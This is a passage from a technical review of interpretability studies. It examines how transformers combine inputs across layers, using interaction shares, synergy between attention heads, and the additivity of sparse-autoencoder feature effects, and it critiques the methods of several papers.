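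A high mode fraction therefore shows that the ABC term follows the answer, not that the model calculates with a cycle of twelve. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found circles of months and weekdays inside language models. They interpreted their interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B as evidence that the models calculate with these circles. The newer result contradicts that account for Llama-3.1-8B, at least for the addition step. Feucht and colleagues did not study questions that require finding the interval between two months, so how the model does that remains open.

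### Beyond months and beyond the last token

Arora and colleagues repeated their experiments on seven models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families, with 3 to 24 billion parameters. Besides months, they tested weekdays, musical notes and clock hours, though they tested hours only on the two Llama models because the others split numbers into single digits. In every case, removing the AB term did damage at an earlier depth than removing the ABC term. Removing the BC or CA term had little effect. In the Gemma models, the shift from the AB term to the ABC term was spread over several layers. The finding doesn't depend on one model or on the calendar, but all the tasks have the same form, and Arora and colleagues adapted the wording so that each model could do them.

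The AB term also carries over between subjects to some extent. Replacing the term in a month prompt with the one from the matching clock prompt restored much of the accuracy lost by removing it. In the Llama models, this replacement made accuracy higher than in the unmodified model, while putting month terms into clock prompts reduced accuracy. The ABC term transferred much less reliably until Arora and colleagues rotated it to match the directions the model uses for the other subject. This difference makes sense because an interval of two is the same for months and hours, while the answers "July" and "7" are different words.

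Whether the result extends to less artificial tasks depends partly on where models combine information. All the measurements are at the last token, so they can't show where the model first computes the relation between A and B. It might do this at the last token, or it might do it earlier, at the position of month B, and then copy the result to the last token.

Studies of related tasks have produced different results. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) restricted Llama-3-8B so that the tokens of a sum such as A + B + C could pass specific information only to the last token, and only in layers 15 and 16. The model still solved 99.5% of the sums it could solve without the restriction. For A − B + C, which has the same form as the month problem, the figure was 96.7% in Llama-3.1-8B. The models therefore don't need to compute a partial result before the last token in these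 sums.

With analogies, the relation seems to form earlier in the text. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, gave three other models prompts such as "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to", where the answer is George Orwell. Stopping the last token from attending to the first item had little effect, but blocking its attention to the second or third item in the middle and upper layers clearly reduced accuracy. They could also decode the relation "author of" from the second item's position. In some failed cases, copying the activation from the second item to the word "as" corrected the answer, which suggests that the model had encoded the relation but not passed it on.

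The month task is an analogy that can be solved with arithmetic, so either account could apply. The restricted model of Mamidanna and colleagues also failed on almost all word problems and Python code, even when the arithmetic was a single addition or subtraction. A prompt about John's conference is closer to a word problem than to a bare sum, and the model may well combine some of the prompt's words before any information reaches the last token. Applying the same split to the activation at month B would show whether the AB term is already there and, if so, at which layer it appears.

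The method is harder to extend to richer tasks. A fourth month would require 20,736 combinations for each prompt variant, and each further month would multiply that number by twelve. Computing the mode fraction also requires a known quantity by which to group the prompts, such as the interval or the answer, and no such quantity is available for most sentences.

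## Small transformers in which the predicted output accounts for the growth

In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained small transformers on synthetic sequences that follow hidden rules, so they knew every quantity that matters for the task. They measured how strongly the rule and the current token interact at each layer. In two of their three main experiments, the interaction share rises with depth. In one of those two, they also checked whether the model's own output accounts for the rise, and found that it mostly does. They conclude that the late interaction is not genuine, but the results also fit the view that the output is itself a combination the model has to build.

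### Dice, Markov chains and regression

The model has to infer the rule, which Yan and colleagues call the task, from the tokens so far. Each model analysed here learned three tasks.

In the dice experiment, a task is a six-sided die with its own bias, and each token is one roll. In the Markov experiment, a task is a table whose rows give the probabilities of the next token after each of six tokens, so the same token can have different likely successors in different tasks. In the regression experiment, a task is a list w of six weights. The sequence alternates between a list x of six random numbers and a number y, which is the weighted sum x·w plus some noise. The model has to predict y from x.

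The dice and Markov models have 6 layers and the regression model has 16. All three have two attention heads per layer and a residual stream of 128 numbers. Yan and colleagues measure the interaction at the end of long sequences (128 tokens for dice and regression, 192 for Markov chains), where the model has plenty of evidence about which task it faces.

### Interaction shares by layer

For dice and Markov chains, three tasks and six tokens give 18 combinations. Yan and colleagues average the activations for each combination and use functional ANOVA to split the variation among the 18 averages into a task effect, a token effect and an interaction. Variation within a combination is at most 7.1% of the total at any layer, so averaging it out makes little difference.

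In the regression experiment, x varies continuously, so there are no groups to average. Yan and colleagues instead fit the activation as a linear function of x, first with the same slopes for every task and then with separate slopes for each. The interaction share is the fraction of the variation explained by the second fit that is not explained by the first.

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
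| Dice | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.013 | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Markov chains | <0.001 | 0.004 | 0.019 | 0.125 | 0.420 | 0.512 |

| Layer | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.081 | 0.117 |

The model infers the task from all the earlier tokens, so the task is not an input in the usual sense. These interactions are therefore between one token and a summary of the context, and the shares don't measure how many tokens are involved.

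Yan and colleagues report only shares, so part of the rise in the interaction share could come from layers that discard task and token effects. That can hardly explain the whole rise for Markov chains, from 0.019 at layer 2 to 0.512 at layer 5. The model would have to remove about 98% of the additive variation to produce that rise without creating or amplifying any interaction.

### What the correct prediction requires

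Once the model has identified the die, the last roll provides no further information about the next one, so the correct prediction depends only on the task and involves no interaction.

In the Markov experiment, the correct prediction is one of 18 rows, determined by the task and the current token together. Yan and colleagues drew the rows independently, so we can calculate how much interaction to expect. Eighteen values can vary around their mean in 17 independent ways, of which 2 belong to the task, 5 to the token and 10 to the interaction. Interactions should therefore make up 10/17, or about 59%, of the variation in the correct prediction on average, which is close to their 51% share in the last layer.

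The regression answer x·w also depends on both, since the weights determine what each number in x contributes. With three random lists of weights, the interaction accounts on average for about two thirds of the variation in the correct answer. Its share of the variation in the activation can be much lower, because the activation has 128 numbers and the answer is a single number.

Substantial growth thus appears only where the correct prediction depends jointly on task and token. This is an inference from the design of the three experiments, since Yan and colleagues do not present the dice model as a control. The dice model is still a good control because it is the same size as the Markov model and also ends by predicting a token, so neither depth nor closeness to the output seems to produce a large interaction on its own. The result also fits *Transformers learn factored representations*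 (2026), which found that transformers tend to represent independent factors of their data in separate, orthogonal parts of the activation.

Still, there are only three tasks, and they differ in more than one respect. A stronger test would change only the amount of interaction in the correct output. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Everyone Was Right*, using networks with a single hidden layer. Their artificial language combines 60 word forms with 4 classes, and they controlled how much the next token depends on the form, the class and the particular combination. The interaction share in the hidden layer was larger when they built more interaction into the language.

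When Houghton and colleagues planted no interaction, the widest networks with ReLU units still had a median interaction share of 0.0056. Across such ReLU networks, the share was distinguishable from zero in 45% of runs, compared with the 5% expected by chance. The dice model's small shares may likewise be a side effect of nonlinear units. These ReLU networks had only one hidden layer, so they can't show growth with depth. Houghton and colleagues also studied six pretrained transformers, in which the interaction between a word and its grammatical class grew across layers.

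### Adding the logits to the regression

To find out what the late interaction in the Markov model consists of, Yan and colleagues recorded the activations at 20 positions near the end of each of 8,192 sequences. They subtracted the average activation at each position, then used linear regression to predict the remainder from the task, the current token and the model's six logits at that position.

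The regression has no term for combinations of task and token, so task and token can explain only additive effects. Only the logits can explain any interaction between them. With all three included, the regression explains 92% to 97% of the variation at every layer.

The contribution of the logits is their partial R²:

(R² with the logits − R² without them) / (1 − R² without them).

Task and token leave some of the variation unexplained, and the partial R² is the fraction of that remainder that the logits explain. For example, if task and token explain 49% of the variation and adding the logits raises this to 93%, the partial R² is 0.44/0.51, or about 0.86.

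The partial R² of the logits rises from 0.04 to 0.05 at layers 0 and 1 to 0.36 at layer 2 and 0.86 at layer 5. The task's partial R² peaks at about 0.7 at layers 2 and 3 and falls to 0.42 by layer 5, while the current token's falls from around 0.9 to 0.73. Yan and colleagues conclude that the logits take over information about both task and token as the activation approaches the output.

These figures are fractions of a remainder that itself changes with depth. We can estimate the remainder from the interaction shares and the variation within combinations, although those come from the last position and the regression from slightly earlier ones:

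| Layer | Variation left over by task and token | Part of the remainder that is interaction | Partial R² of the logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | under 3% | 0.04–0.05 |
| 1 | 7% | 5% | 0.04–0.05 |
| 2 | 5% | 39% | 0.36 |
| 3 | 14% | 91% | between 0.36 and 0.86 |
| 4 | 42% | 98% | between 0.36 and 0.86 |
| 5 | 51% | 99% | 0.86 |

If the logits explained all of the interaction and nothing else, the last two columns would be equal. They are close at layers 0 to 2 and differ somewhat at layer 5. So the rise from 0.04 to 0.86 largely repeats the rise in the interaction share. It isn't evidence that the interaction gradually comes to resemble the output, because the small interaction at layer 2 may already resemble it.

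### What the test can separate

Yan and colleagues conclude from the test that the late departure from additivity "is not a genuine task-token interaction". But the logits of a well-trained Markov model themselves depend on the combination of task and token, so including them in a regression can hide an interaction. For example, the AND unit ReLU(a + b − 1) computes only an interaction between a and b. If a network's output is five times the unit's value, a regression of the unit on a, b and the output fits perfectly and leaves no interaction unexplained.

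The logits would absorb some of the interaction even if they were unrelated to the activation. The interaction can vary in ten independent ways, and six logits cover five or six of them, since adding the same constant to all six leaves the prediction unchanged and so only five need to matter. Six random functions of task and token would therefore absorb 50% to 60% of the late interaction on average. The observed 86% is clearly higher, but it should be compared with a suitable baseline rather than with zero. Logits from a second model, trained on different tables, would provide one.

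At the last layer, part of the relationship is also built in, because the model computes its logits from that very activation.

The high partial R² makes it unlikely that most of the growth came from an interaction unrelated to the prediction, such as late layers giving each token a different code in each task without using those codes to predict anything. The test can't distinguish preparing the output from combining task and token, because in the Markov task the correct output is that combination. Yan and colleagues ran the test only on the Markov model, so it provides no information about the smaller rise in the regression experiment.

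### Whether preparing the output counts as composition

There is a reasonable case for excluding the last layers. If they only convert a finished result into scores, we can learn little from their interactions about how a network builds complex features. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026), a study of reasoning in language models, omits the last two layers from an attention map on the grounds that attention there reflects "output formation rather than reasoning computation".

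Kim (2026), in *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, found that the role of activations changes abruptly at about that depth. In an ordinary 12-layer transformer, the activation at each position has to both store context for later tokens and predict the next one. A linear probe identified the previous token fairly well at layer 10 (loss 2.16) but much less well at layer 12 (loss 3.98). The last two layers seem to replace stored context with the prediction.

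But producing a prediction can involve much more than converting a finished result into scores. Kim also trained models with separate sets of layers for storage and prediction. In these models, the attention heads in the prediction layers did most of the matching that lets a model find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it.

Yan and colleagues' theory gives the best reason to count output preparation as composition in the Markov task. They prove that if an activation is simply the sum of a task vector and a token vector, two more transformer blocks are enough to produce the correct prediction. In their construction, the first of these blocks has one ReLU unit for each combination of task and token, which acts as an AND unit for the two. Three tasks and six tokens therefore require 18 units.

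The proof shows what a network could do, and the trained model may work differently. Either way, the later layers must create or amplify the interaction, because the correct logits contain a large one and the activation at layer 2 contains very little.

An intervention on the trained model supports this. Yan and colleagues replaced the task component of the activation at layer 3 with a random mixture of the three tasks and left the rest unchanged. The model's output moved towards the prediction that this mixture implies for the current token. Its KL divergence from that prediction, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical, fell from 0.231 to 0.062, so the match was close but not perfect. When they used random vectors of the same length as the task vectors instead, the divergence was 0.223. Since they changed only the task component, layers 4 and 5 must have combined it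 with information about the token. This is more direct evidence of combining than the rising share.

The regression model also appears to compute its combination well before the last layers. In a version trained on many more tasks, Yan and colleagues looked for the activation directions that matter most for predicting unfamiliar tasks. From layer 5 onwards, these directions mainly followed the product of the current x and the weights estimated from the context, most closely at layer 12 of 16. This product is the model's answer, so it counts as output preparation, but excluding only the last two layers would not remove it.

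There is some evidence from pretrained models that outputs are often composites of this kind. *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* describes models that learn to encode the task and, at the same time, learn decoding algorithms that depend on the task. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tested whether the log-probability of a correct answer is the sum of one effect for the fact and another for the type of question. The interaction between the two was statistically significant at every stage of training examined. Its size matters more here, since even a tiny interaction is significant with enough data.

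To illustrate this, Yan and colleagues filled the prompt of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a persona's yes-or-no answers, then asked whether the model would make a new statement. At layer 12, the activations for all 12 test statements moved towards the same point, which represents the persona. At the last layer, the activations for statements the persona would deny separated from the others along the direction of the answer. The correct answer depends on the persona and the statement together, so a model that answers correctly has to combine them. But Yan and colleagues did not measure interaction shares in any pretrained model, and they leave open how the last layers re-encode the task.

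The two readings are hard to tell apart here because the only combination the Markov task needs is the answer itself. They are easier to distinguish when a task needs an intermediate result, such as the interval between two months that Arora and colleagues found before the answer appeared. The correct logits in that task contain only a three-way interaction, so they could not account for the pairwise interaction in the activation.

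## Synergy between attention heads peaks in the middle layers

In the Markov model, the interaction share was largest in the last layer. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) measured synergy, a statistical form of interaction between components of a network. They found that synergy dominates in the middle layers of large language models, and redundancy in the early and late layers. Both results can be right, because synergy between components doesn't measure how far a layer has combined the inputs.

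### Synergy and redundancy

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one quantity reduces our uncertainty about another. Learning the result of a fair coin toss gives one bit. Suppose we toss two fair coins and write down 1 if they land differently and 0 if they land the same, which is the XOR function. Seeing only one coin leaves the number equally likely to be 0 or 1, so either coin alone gives zero bits about the number, but both together give one bit. Synergy is the information that two sources carry together and neither carries alone.

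Redundancy is information that either source would provide by itself. If two sources are both exact copies of the target, each gives the full bit and the second adds nothing to the first. A source can also carry unique information, which the other source lacks. Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer proposed in 2010, divides the information that two sources give about a target into these parts:

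joint information = redundancy + unique to source 1 + unique to source 2 + synergy.

The information from one source alone is its unique part plus the redundancy. Researchers can measure the mutual information for each source and for both together, but these three values can't determine four unknown parts, so one part has to be defined separately. Researchers often set redundancy equal to the smaller of the two sources' individual information. Synergy is then the joint information minus the larger of the two, which for XOR is 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

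### Pairs of heads from one token to the next

A transformer layer has several attention heads, each with its own attention weights and output vector. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues measured each head's activity as the length of its output vector for each generated token, using models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. In DeepSeek V2 Lite, where each token passes through only some of many small networks called experts, they recorded the activity of the experts instead.

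The models generated 100 tokens in response to each of 60 prompts, ten in each of six categories. The tasks ranged from correcting grammar and doing simple sums to inventing a sport for Mars and writing a dialogue in which one character comforts another.

Integrated information decomposition extends the four-part split to changes over time. The sources are the activities of two heads at one token, and the targets are the same heads' activities at the next token. At each token, information can be redundant, unique to the first head, unique to the second head, or synergistic, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 combinations. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues use two of them, counting information that is synergistic at both tokens as synergy and information that is redundant at both as redundancy.

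They average these quantities over time, over prompts and over all the pairs a head belongs to. Then they rank every head in the model by synergy and again by redundancy, and subtract the redundancy rank from the synergy rank. If ranks run from 1 (lowest) to 1,000, a head with rank 800 for synergy and 300 for redundancy scores 500. A layer's score is the average of its heads' scores, rescaled so that models of different sizes fit on one plot.

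In all the models, the middle layers had the highest scores and the early and late layers the lowest. The name "synergistic core" comes from brain research. *A synergistic core for human brain evolution and cognition* (Luppi, Mediano and colleagues, 2022) linked redundant interactions to sensory and motor processing and synergistic ones to complex cognition. In Pythia-1B, a language model with public snapshots from its training, the peak in the middle layers was absent at the earliest steps and formed gradually, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it.

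Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, applied the same decomposition to answers to ten school-level mathematics problems. They subtracted the redundancy score from the synergy score directly, without converting to ranks. The synergistic heads again lay away from the two ends, but their exact position varied:

| Model | Where synergistic heads were concentrated |
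|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Early to middle layers |
| Qwen3-8B | Middle layers |
| Qwen3-14B | A broad range of early to middle layers |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Intermediate layers, alternating with redundant heads |
| Gemma 3 12B | A broad and noisy range of inner layers |

How synergy changes with depth also depends on which component is measured. When Zhang, Shen and colleagues used only the small networks that process each position separately, the scores in Qwen3-8B changed gradually, and synergy grew stronger towards the later intermediate layers. A pronounced middle region appeared when they added the output of attention.

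### Disturbing and training the synergistic heads

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues tested whether the synergistic heads matter to the model by removing heads one after another, starting with the most synergistic. This changed the model's next-token probabilities more than removing heads in random order did. The result held in all four models they tested, with five random orders for comparison.

They then added random noise to a quarter of the heads and tested the models on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Accuracy fell most when they added noise to the most synergistic quarter, less for a random quarter, and least for the most redundant quarter. Zhang, Shen and colleagues found the same ranking in a similar test on Gemma 3 12B.

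Reinforcement learning produced a similar contrast between synergistic and redundant heads. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B while updating only half of the model's heads, with five runs for each choice of heads. On the MATH benchmark, updating the synergistic half beat updating a random half by about 1.4 standard deviations across runs, and the redundant half by about 5.0. When they trained the model on worked solutions instead, the three choices did not differ significantly.

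These interventions show that the ranking picks out heads that matter, but not that those heads matter because of their synergy. The most synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers, while randomly selected heads are spread across the whole model, so the comparison is partly between middle layers and other layers. Comparing more and less synergistic heads within the same layer would separate the effect of synergy from the effect of layer position.

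Much smaller networks provide some evidence of that kind. In *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2022) trained networks with two hidden layers of ten neurons each, either to compute XOR or to copy one of two inputs. When they removed neurons from each layer in order of synergy, losing the most synergistic neurons did more damage than losing the least synergistic ones, especially in the XOR networks. Training with dropout, which switches off neurons at random, made the networks more redundant and more robust, but the XOR networks remained sensitive to the loss of synergistic neurons. Because the comparison is between neurons in the same layer, it supports a role for synergy itself, at least when the task requires combining inputs.

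### Why the hump can coexist with rising interactions

Interactions between inputs reflect how the inputs combine, while synergy between heads reflects how information is distributed among components, so one can rise as the other falls. Suppose an early layer computes the XOR of two inputs and several late heads each copy the result. The interaction between the inputs then accounts for all the variation in those heads, but the heads are redundant with one another because any one of them gives the result. If instead one head carries the first input and another carries the second, neither head has combined the inputs, but the pair is synergistic about the XOR.

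Synergy might therefore fall in late layers if a model finished combining its inputs and then spread the result over many heads. In the month task, for example, several late heads could all carry "July" while the three-way interaction remained large. Nobody has measured both quantities in the same model on the same task, so this is only a possibility.

The measure is also purely statistical. It describes how well the activity of two heads at one token predicts their activity at the next, without masking or otherwise changing the inputs. A third component that drives both heads could therefore create the dependence. Reducing each output vector to its length also discards much of what the head represents, since vectors for March and May may be equally long. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the length is a simplification.

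The score is also relative, since it subtracts a head's redundancy rank from its synergy rank. A late head with rank 900 for synergy and 950 for redundancy scores −50, whereas a middle head with ranks 500 and 200 scores 300, although the late head has more synergy. Synergy could therefore rise right up to the last layer while the score peaked in the middle, if redundancy rose faster near the end. The rank differences also average to zero across the model, so high scores in some layers require low scores in others. Plotting synergy and redundancy separately for each layer, in bits, would show whether the late decline comes from falling synergy or rising redundancy.

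Another difficulty is that each head's synergy is averaged over its pairs with heads in every other layer. In a model with 32 layers, the first layer is on average 16 layers away from the others, while a middle layer is only about 8 away. If training makes synergy stronger between nearby layers, the average will peak in the middle even if synergy doesn't otherwise depend on depth. Averaging only over pairs that are the same number of layers apart would remove this effect.

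### Emergence as synergy

In an October position paper, *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) argue for giving such measures a larger role. They object that researchers use "synergy" and "emergence" for too many things, from circuits inside a model to teams of AI agents that outperform a single agent. They propose that a system's behaviour should count as emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. Rosas also worked on the synergistic-core study.

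One of their tests takes a quantity V that summarises the whole system, such as a group's total error, and asks whether it predicts its own future better than the parts do:

Ψ = I(V now; V later) − Σ I(part k now; V later),

where I is mutual information and the sum covers all the parts. A positive value suggests synergy. A negative value is inconclusive, because information that ten parts share is subtracted ten times and can hide synergy that is really there.

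A single criterion would make claims easier to compare and give researchers something to test instead of an impression that the whole exceeds its parts. But the criterion is easy to meet, since even one XOR gate carries synergistic information about its output. Passing the test therefore can't distinguish a feature built up over many layers from one nonlinear unit. The proposal also needs a definition of synergy that researchers can agree on.

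### Objections to the measures

There is no agreed definition of synergy. The earlier AND unit has two independent inputs, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The inputs together give 0.811 bits about the output, and each alone gives 0.311. If redundancy is the smaller individual amount, synergy is 0.811 − 0.311 = 0.5 bits. Riedl and Rosas also work through a definition in which synergy is the most we can learn about the output from a signal that reveals nothing about either input alone. The best such signal is whether the two inputs match, which gives 0.311 bits. Synergy is therefore 62% of the total information under the first definition and 38% under the second. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) instead derives synergy from a definition of unique information.

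Riedl and Rosas accept that no definition is best for every purpose, because some of the properties researchers want from one are incompatible. They recommend reporting results under more than one definition. They also argue that simpler measures are not enough, because plain mutual information mixes synergy with redundancy. They consider the decomposition a useful vocabulary even where nobody can calculate it in full.

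The choice of definition could matter a great deal for attention heads. According to Riedl and Rosas, the synergistic-core study sets redundancy equal to the smaller amount of information that either source gives alone, and they warn that this rule can produce redundancy between unrelated sources. It can also produce synergy between them. Suppose each of two heads gives 1 bit about its own next activity and nothing about the other's. Each alone gives 1 bit about the pair's next state, and together they give 2, so the rule gives 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy even though the heads are unrelated. In Zhang, Shen and colleagues' version for two time steps, the synergy that persists from one token to the next is 2 bits, and negative terms elsewhere keep the total correct.

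Middle-layer heads could therefore score highly just because their activity is easy to predict from one token to the next. A fairly easy check would be to pair one head's activity in one response with another head's activity in a different response. This preserves each head's predictability but breaks any link between the two, so any remaining synergy is an artifact of the measure. Riedl and Rosas likewise recommend comparing such scores with those from shuffled data.

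Analyzing only pairs of attention heads misses synergy that requires three or more. For example, if the target is 1 when an odd number of three fair coins land heads, any two coins give zero bits about it, so no pair shows synergy, but all three together give one bit. A full decomposition would include this case, but the number of terms grows from 4 for two sources to 18 for three and more than 7 million for six, and even the smallest version of GPT-2 has 144 attention heads.

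A shortage of data makes triples of heads harder to study. Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, reports that every triple of heads tested was redundant, including those in the first layers of GPT-2 and BERT. That study uses yet another definition, based on the token each head attends to most. In BERT, almost every pair of heads shared 6.215 units of information, which is the natural logarithm of the number of examples, 500. Pairs get this value when every example produces a different reading, which makes any two heads appear to match perfectly whatever they do. The redundancy in BERT may therefore reflect the number of examples more than the heads.

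## Interactions between a layer and the output fall with depth

Synergy scores are measured by observing a network as it runs. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) instead removed parts of a layer's activation in language models and tested whether the effects on the output add up. When the effects don't add up, the parts have an output-side interaction. These interactions mostly shrink with depth.

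### Removing features in random combinations

Ma and colleagues use sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which write an activation as a sum of a few learned features plus an error. For each prompt, they take the 16 most active features at one layer and one token position. They keep a random subset of the 16, subtract the contributions of the others from the activation, and run the remaining layers. The rest of the activation, including the error, stays fixed, so keeping all 16 features gives the model's normal output.

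Sixteen features have 65,536 subsets. Ma and colleagues sample 384 of them per prompt, keeping each feature with probability one half. They use 256 of these subsets to fit the response and the other 128 to test the fit. The first-order fit has a constant and one effect per feature. The pairwise fit adds a term for each of the 120 pairs of features.

The main models are Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The six behaviours are copying a name, making a verb agree with its subject, choosing a gendered pronoun, completing a factual statement, comparing numbers, and identifying an indirect object. For indirect objects, an example prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and the correct next word is "Mary". The response is usually the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers, but for factual statements it is the logit of the target word.

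Subtracting two features together changes the activation by exactly the sum of the changes from subtracting each one alone. Any interaction in the response must therefore arise in the remaining layers or the readout.

### The additivity residual

The additivity residual is the fraction of the response's variance across feature subsets that the best first-order fit does not explain. Because each feature is kept or removed independently, this fraction is the interaction share from functional ANOVA, with features in place of inputs.

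Suppose the logit difference is 0 with neither of two features, 2 with only the first, 1 with only the second, and 4 with both. The interaction is 4 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 1. Around the mean of 1.75, the first feature's effect is ±1.25, the second's is ±0.75 and the interaction term is ±0.25. Squaring these gives variances of 1.5625, 0.5625 and 0.0625. The residual is the interaction's share of the total variance, 0.0625/2.1875, or about 2.9%, even though the joint effect is a third larger than the sum of the separate effects. An interaction can therefore matter for a particular pair of features even when the residual is small.

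The pairwise share is the fraction of this residual that the pairwise terms explain. It can be high even when no pair has any effect without a third feature. For example, if a unit is active only when three features are all present, the three pairwise terms and the three-way term each contribute the same amount to the variance, so the pairwise share is 3/4.

### Early and late layers

The table gives median residuals at the first and last layers sampled, and at a layer in between for the two models where Ma and colleagues sampled a later one:

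| Model and layer | Copying | Factual statements | Indirect objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B, layer 9 | 0.112 | 0.172 | 0.226 |
| Gemma-3 4B, layer 22 | 0.037 | 0.053 | 0.042 |
| Gemma-3 4B, layer 29 | 0.012 | 0.076 | 0.073 |
| Mistral-7B, layer 8 | 0.177 | 0.266 | 0.127 |
| Mistral-7B, layer 24 | 0.020 | 0.055 | 0.015 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 8 | 0.200 | 0.282 | 0.215 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 21 | 0.045 | 0.077 | 0.042 |
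| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 27 | 0.256 | 0.092 | 0.177 |

The residual falls from the first to the last sampled layer in eight of the nine comparisons, all except copying in Llama. Most of the changes are far too large to come from the choice of subsets, since drawing a new set of 384 subsets typically changes a prompt's residual by about 14%.

The pairwise share rises in all nine comparisons. For indirect objects in Mistral, it rises from 0.34 to 0.76 because interactions among larger groups fade faster than those between pairs, not because pairs grow stronger. The whole residual falls about eightfold, while the part that pairs can't explain falls more than twentyfold.

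Deeper layers have fewer layers between them and the output, which would produce this pattern. If each layer could only add its inputs and multiply them in pairs, one remaining layer could create interactions between two features, two could create interactions among up to four, and three among up to eight. Real layers are less restricted, but near the output there are still fewer layers left to combine features into large groups.

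The measured shares are probably too low. The pairwise fit estimates 137 coefficients from 256 subsets, so it fits some chance patterns and does worse on new subsets. The usual approximation for least squares is that this overfitting multiplies the unexplained variance by 1 + k/(n − k − 1) for k coefficients and n samples, which is about 2.2 here and 1.07 for the first-order fit. The approximation closely matches how the pairwise error fell when Ma and colleagues fitted on more subsets. Correcting for overfitting raises Mistral's shares to roughly 0.67 and 0.88, which is still an increase, but a smaller one than measured.

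### Rotating the features

At each later layer, fewer layers remain to run and a different SAE supplies the features. If the effects of later SAEs' features were more separate, the residual would fall for that reason alone.

To investigate this, Ma and colleagues replace the 16 contributions with random mixtures of them. The mixtures cover the same 16-dimensional space and have the same sum. Three contributions u, v and w, for example, could become

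(−u + 2v + 2w)/3, (2u − v + 2w)/3 and (2u + 2v − w)/3.

This rotation leaves the total at u + v + w, so keeping all three components restores the original activation. But removing one of them now changes the amounts of all three features.

With these mixtures, the residual again falls from early to late layers in eight of nine comparisons. There is no reason to expect random mixtures to become more meaningful with depth, so at least part of the fall comes from having less computation left between the layer and the output. The control doesn't completely separate the two causes, because each layer's SAE still determines which 16-dimensional space the experiment tests.

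The residual also depends on the choice of features. SAE features have a lower residual than the mixtures in all 33 combinations of model, behaviour and layer in the depth experiment. This can happen if, for example, a later layer has one ReLU unit for each of u, v and w, and the response is the sum of the three units. Each feature then contributes 1, whatever else is present, and the residual is zero. Keeping only the first mixture leaves −1/3 of u and 2/3 of each of v and w, so the response is 4/3. The second mixture alone also gives 4/3, but the two together give 2. The interaction is therefore −2/3, although the later layer treats the original features separately.

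The size of the advantage varies a good deal. In Mistral, the residual for subject–verb agreement is 0.022 with SAE features and 0.120 with mixtures. For number comparison, the two residuals are almost equal, at 0.065 and 0.066.

The advantage may also arise partly because the mixtures produce activations that rarely occur in the model, and the model may respond less additively to these. A random rotation of 16 features leaves about one feature in six at a negative amount and about one in six above its original strength, while SAE features always stay at 0 or 1 times their original strength. The mixtures don't remove more of the activation, as measured by average squared size, because rotation preserves that quantity.

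Still, SAEs do better here than in some other tests. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) compared trained SAEs with versions whose feature directions or activation patterns were constrained to random values. The random versions scored about the same as the trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). However, Ma and colleagues' rotations are a different baseline, because they mix features that a trained SAE has already selected.

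### Why the residual vanishes at a linear readout

Let h₀ be the activation without any of the 16 features, and let δᵢ be the contribution of feature i. If the rest of the computation is only a weighted sum with weights w and a constant c, the response to keeping a subset S is

c + w·(h₀ + Σ δᵢ) = (c + w·h₀) + Σ w·δᵢ,

where the sums run over the features in S. Each feature adds w·δᵢ regardless of the others, so a first-order fit is exact and the residual is zero. This holds for any features, including random mixtures. Ma and colleagues confirmed it by reading a weighted sum directly from the altered activation, which gave residuals no larger than about 10⁻¹³.

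The normalisation step before the logits is an exception. It divides the activation by a measure of its size, so a feature that increases that size weakens the effect of every other feature. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this effect in GPT-2 Small. They subtracted each attention head's output just before the final normalisation and compared the change in the correct token's logit with an estimate that held the divisor fixed. The estimates were off by 49% of the average effect. After they removed normalisation and fine-tuned the model, the error was zero.

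The final normalisation can thus considerably distort the effects of single heads, but it does not necessarily leave a large additivity residual. In Pythia-70M, which has six layers, the residual for copying fell from 0.137 at layer 1 to 0.0007 at layer 5, the last. Pairs explained 99.8% of the remaining residual.

### Opposite slopes in one network

Input-side curves accumulate computation with depth, while output-side curves lose it, as the earlier network with two AND units shows. Its first layer computes u = ReLU(a + b − 1) and passes c on, and its second computes ReLU(u + c − 1). Suppose that a, b and c vary independently between 0 and 1 for the input-side shares. For the output-side shares, start with all three at 1 and randomly keep or remove the parts present at each stage:

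| Stage | Input-side interaction share | Output-side interaction share |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs a, b and c | 0 | 4/7 |
| After the first layer: u and c | 1/7 | 1/3 |
| After the second layer: the output | 4/7 | 0 |

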